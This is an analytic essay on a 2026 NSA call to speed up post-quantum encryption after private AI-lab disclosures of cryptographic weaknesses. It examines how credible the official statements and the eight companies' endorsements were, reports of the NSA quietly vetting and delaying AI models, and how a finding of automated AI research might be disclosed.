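The NSA told the people who run the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Sabin notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026) that the NSA didn't say whether the private disclosures went beyond what was already public. Readers had to guess, and the obvious guess was Anthropic's paper from two days earlier.

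Independent cryptographers had already reviewed that paper and found no cause for concern. According to ABC News' *Do not ignore this* (2026), they called the scale of the attack "galactic" because it would take vastly more computation than older attacks that were already impractical. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the NSA's warning was about other weaknesses, which they described as unrelated to the published research and harmless to the post-quantum standards.

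For three days, a careful reader could have mistaken expert reassurance about one discovery for reassurance about another. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) correctly reported that the connection was unclear. A declarant that withholds its evidence should at least say which public evidence its claim isn't based on. That would have taken one sentence, and it's hard to see what secret it would have revealed.

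The official reassurance was also ambiguous, because a threat that isn't "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few targets or widespread in two years. The joint statement from the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director included neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. Officials did disclose in it that they had reached their assessment in consultation with the companies that made the discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic, in turn, consulted the government on what to disclose and when. The two sides' statements therefore corroborated each other less than they seemed to.

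### Who vouched for it

The eight companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. They joined the call after private briefings, according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026). Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal."

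The eight companies compete with one another, most of them hadn't announced any discovery, and they face large bills for upgrading their own systems. Their support is therefore more informative than a statement from OpenAI and Anthropic alone, although some of them sell cloud and security services that customers may need for the upgrade. But their joint statement endorsed the upgrade, which most of them already favoured, and didn't vouch for the secret discoveries. If they all relied on the same briefing, their signatures are also closer to a single endorsement than to eight independent ones.

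OpenAI and Anthropic backed their claims by promising to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, with the critical systems finished sooner. If they had invented the danger, they would be spending that money for nothing. Outsiders can check part of this promise, because anyone who connects to a website can see which kind of encryption it offers, but they can't check the internal systems.

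The companies also reported finding the weaknesses separately. This would be good evidence if outsiders could confirm it, because two rivals are less likely to both make the same mistake than one company is to make it alone. But the statement leaves unclear whether they found the same weaknesses, and the companies withheld the exact dates. If each had published a cryptographic fingerprint of its findings before talking to the other, it could later prove the order of events.

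### Cryptographers and allies

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that many experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but thought businesses should upgrade quickly anyway. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, said in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) that the warning surprised him and that such warnings from the NSA were "quite rare".

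A partial precedent is the NSA's announcement in August 2015 that it would move to quantum-resistant encryption. The agency gave little explanation, and advised organisations that hadn't finished an earlier upgrade not to spend much on it. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, examines the theories that followed, including the idea that the NSA had secretly broken some widely used encryption. Nobody has shown that it had. The ordinary explanation, that a long upgrade has to begin early, still fits the facts.

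Cryptographers had other reasons to be suspicious, since the NSA breaks codes as well as recommending them. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that it had planted a weakness in an American standard for generating random numbers, which the government's standards institute later withdrew. But the December warning ran partly against the NSA's interests, because the agency will find it harder to read foreigners' messages if they upgrade their encryption. If it had wanted only to exploit the weaknesses, it would have kept quiet about them.

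Allied governments had only the public text to judge the claim by, unless they received more in private. Only American agencies signed the December statement, whereas agencies from five countries had signed the Five Eyes warning in June. The allies' codes may have been at risk, and American companies and a foreign intelligence service knew more about the danger than the allies did.

The allies could act without taking much on trust. Britain and the European Union had already published timetables in 2025, under which the most important systems should move by about 2030 and nearly everything else by 2035. They needed to know whether those dates were now too late. They couldn't learn this from the public statements, because the answer depends on which algorithms are weak and how much computing an attack would need.

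Waiting for proof would also be risky. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, so a late upgrade can't protect the messages they have taken. Even people who are far from convinced can reasonably follow such advice if upgrading early costs little compared with the damage it might prevent.

The confusion still did damage. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes mixed messages that left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrencies plunged and security companies' shares soared. By Saturday an American official was assuring people they didn't need to hoard food.

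### A quieter kind of control

A day after that reassurance, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies hadn't broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it.

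This doesn't contradict the companies' public statement that the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public. If only a few American companies have both the method and the computing power, the public may be safe for now. But readers would judge the danger quite differently if they knew the companies believed a break was within reach. The statement left out how close the companies thought a break was, just as Anthropic's report that its research was "not yet" twice as fast left out how close it was to that speed. The word "plausibly" is also VandeHei's, and nobody has given a probability.

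The account comes from one outlet and cites no named sources, so it deserves some caution. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic's public statement of December 5, which cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies may have been replying politely to a request that wasn't yet public.

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approved of how the government handled the encryption problem. If the report is right, the practice is in tension with an order that disclaims any power to license models. It needn't violate the order, because a company can agree to a request it has no legal duty to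 follow.

Outsiders can't count these decisions or tell which models they affected. When a company releases a model late, the cause could be an ordinary technical problem, the company's own caution or an NSA finding. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers were already complaining in August about an "ad-hoc" strategy. Publishing yearly totals of models examined, delayed and rejected would let Congress see whether the system was still voluntary, and would reveal almost nothing about any one model.

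### Comparing June with December

| | Mythos directive | Encryption warning |
|---|---|---|
| Who joined the government | The company concerned objected | Eight companies, including at least two that had made the discoveries |
| Did their interests differ? | Yes, and they openly disagreed | Partly: the companies are rivals, but most already wanted the upgrade |
| What the government wanted | Immediate loss of access to two models | Faster work on an upgrade that was already due |
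| Evidence that followed | None in public | A few facts within three days, but nothing outsiders could test |
| What outsiders may learn later | Perhaps nothing | The mathematics, once publication is safe |

The encryption warning met less resistance, and the evidence can't be the reason, because outsiders had hardly any in either case. Earlier declarations of this kind suggest that the size of the request matters a great deal, and these two episodes fit that pattern. But they also differ in who joined, so they can't show which factor mattered more.

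The two cases also differ in whether anyone could test the claims later. A mathematical weakness is the same for everyone, so once most systems have moved to new encryption, the companies could publish their methods and any competent cryptographer could check them. They might offer some proof sooner, for example by solving a small version of the problem set by outside cryptographers. But even a small demonstration could show attackers where to look, so the companies have a fair reason to hesitate. The Mythos directive contained no comparable claim to test.

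### If the finding were about research

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, could be responsible for a declaration about AI research. He oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House AI task force that Trump announced in October. VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice.

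The arrangement has an advantage because the 2009 order on classified information lets the director declassify intelligence after consulting the agency that produced it. Clayton could therefore publish part of the evidence for a finding, or clear an outside panel to examine it. If he refused, he could argue that disclosure would be dangerous, but not that the decision was someone else's.

The drawback is that the same person would oversee the analysts and lead a body with a policy to promote. In his statement on encryption, Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to America's commercial leadership. A finding that a Chinese laboratory had automated its research would help justify more support for American companies, while the same finding about an American company might strengthen demands for the regulation that Trump opposes. Sceptics would therefore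 have reason to discount the foreign finding and take the domestic one more seriously, even if the analysts had been equally careful with both.

The form of the announcement would also matter, because ODNI's analytic standards would apply to an intelligence assessment but not to a press release from a task force. In December the government used the word "assessment" but gave none of the detail that the standards call for.

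The administration now calls AI in general "Super Intelligence", or SI, and the December statement used the term for models already on the market. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that is far better than people at almost everything. If officials announced that SI was doing most of a company's research, many people would think they were claiming much more than the evidence supported.

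The government would also find it harder to gather a group like the eight companies. Encryption protects all of them, and none loses much if the others upgrade too. A finding that one company had automated its research would imply that it was ahead, which its rivals would be reluctant to advertise. Some might endorse the finding, hoping regulators would slow the leader down. An endorsement from a rival with nothing to gain would be unusually persuasive, but the rival would first need to see the leader's work records, and the leader has strong commercial reasons to refuse access.

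There would also be no obvious counterpart to the encryption upgrade, a precaution that people had already planned and would benefit from anyway. The government would need little proof to ask companies to improve their security or report more about their internal models. Asking them to stop training models, or asking allies to cut off sales to China, would be closer to the Mythos directive, but with far larger losses.

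Outsiders might not hear for some time about a finding that AI research has been automated. According to VandeHei, the private conversations about encryption began in the summer and stayed secret for months, and the NSA then issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. A finding about AI research could follow the same pattern, with rumours spreading before officials had agreed on what to disclose. If so, the first public version might again leave people unsure which evidence it referred to.
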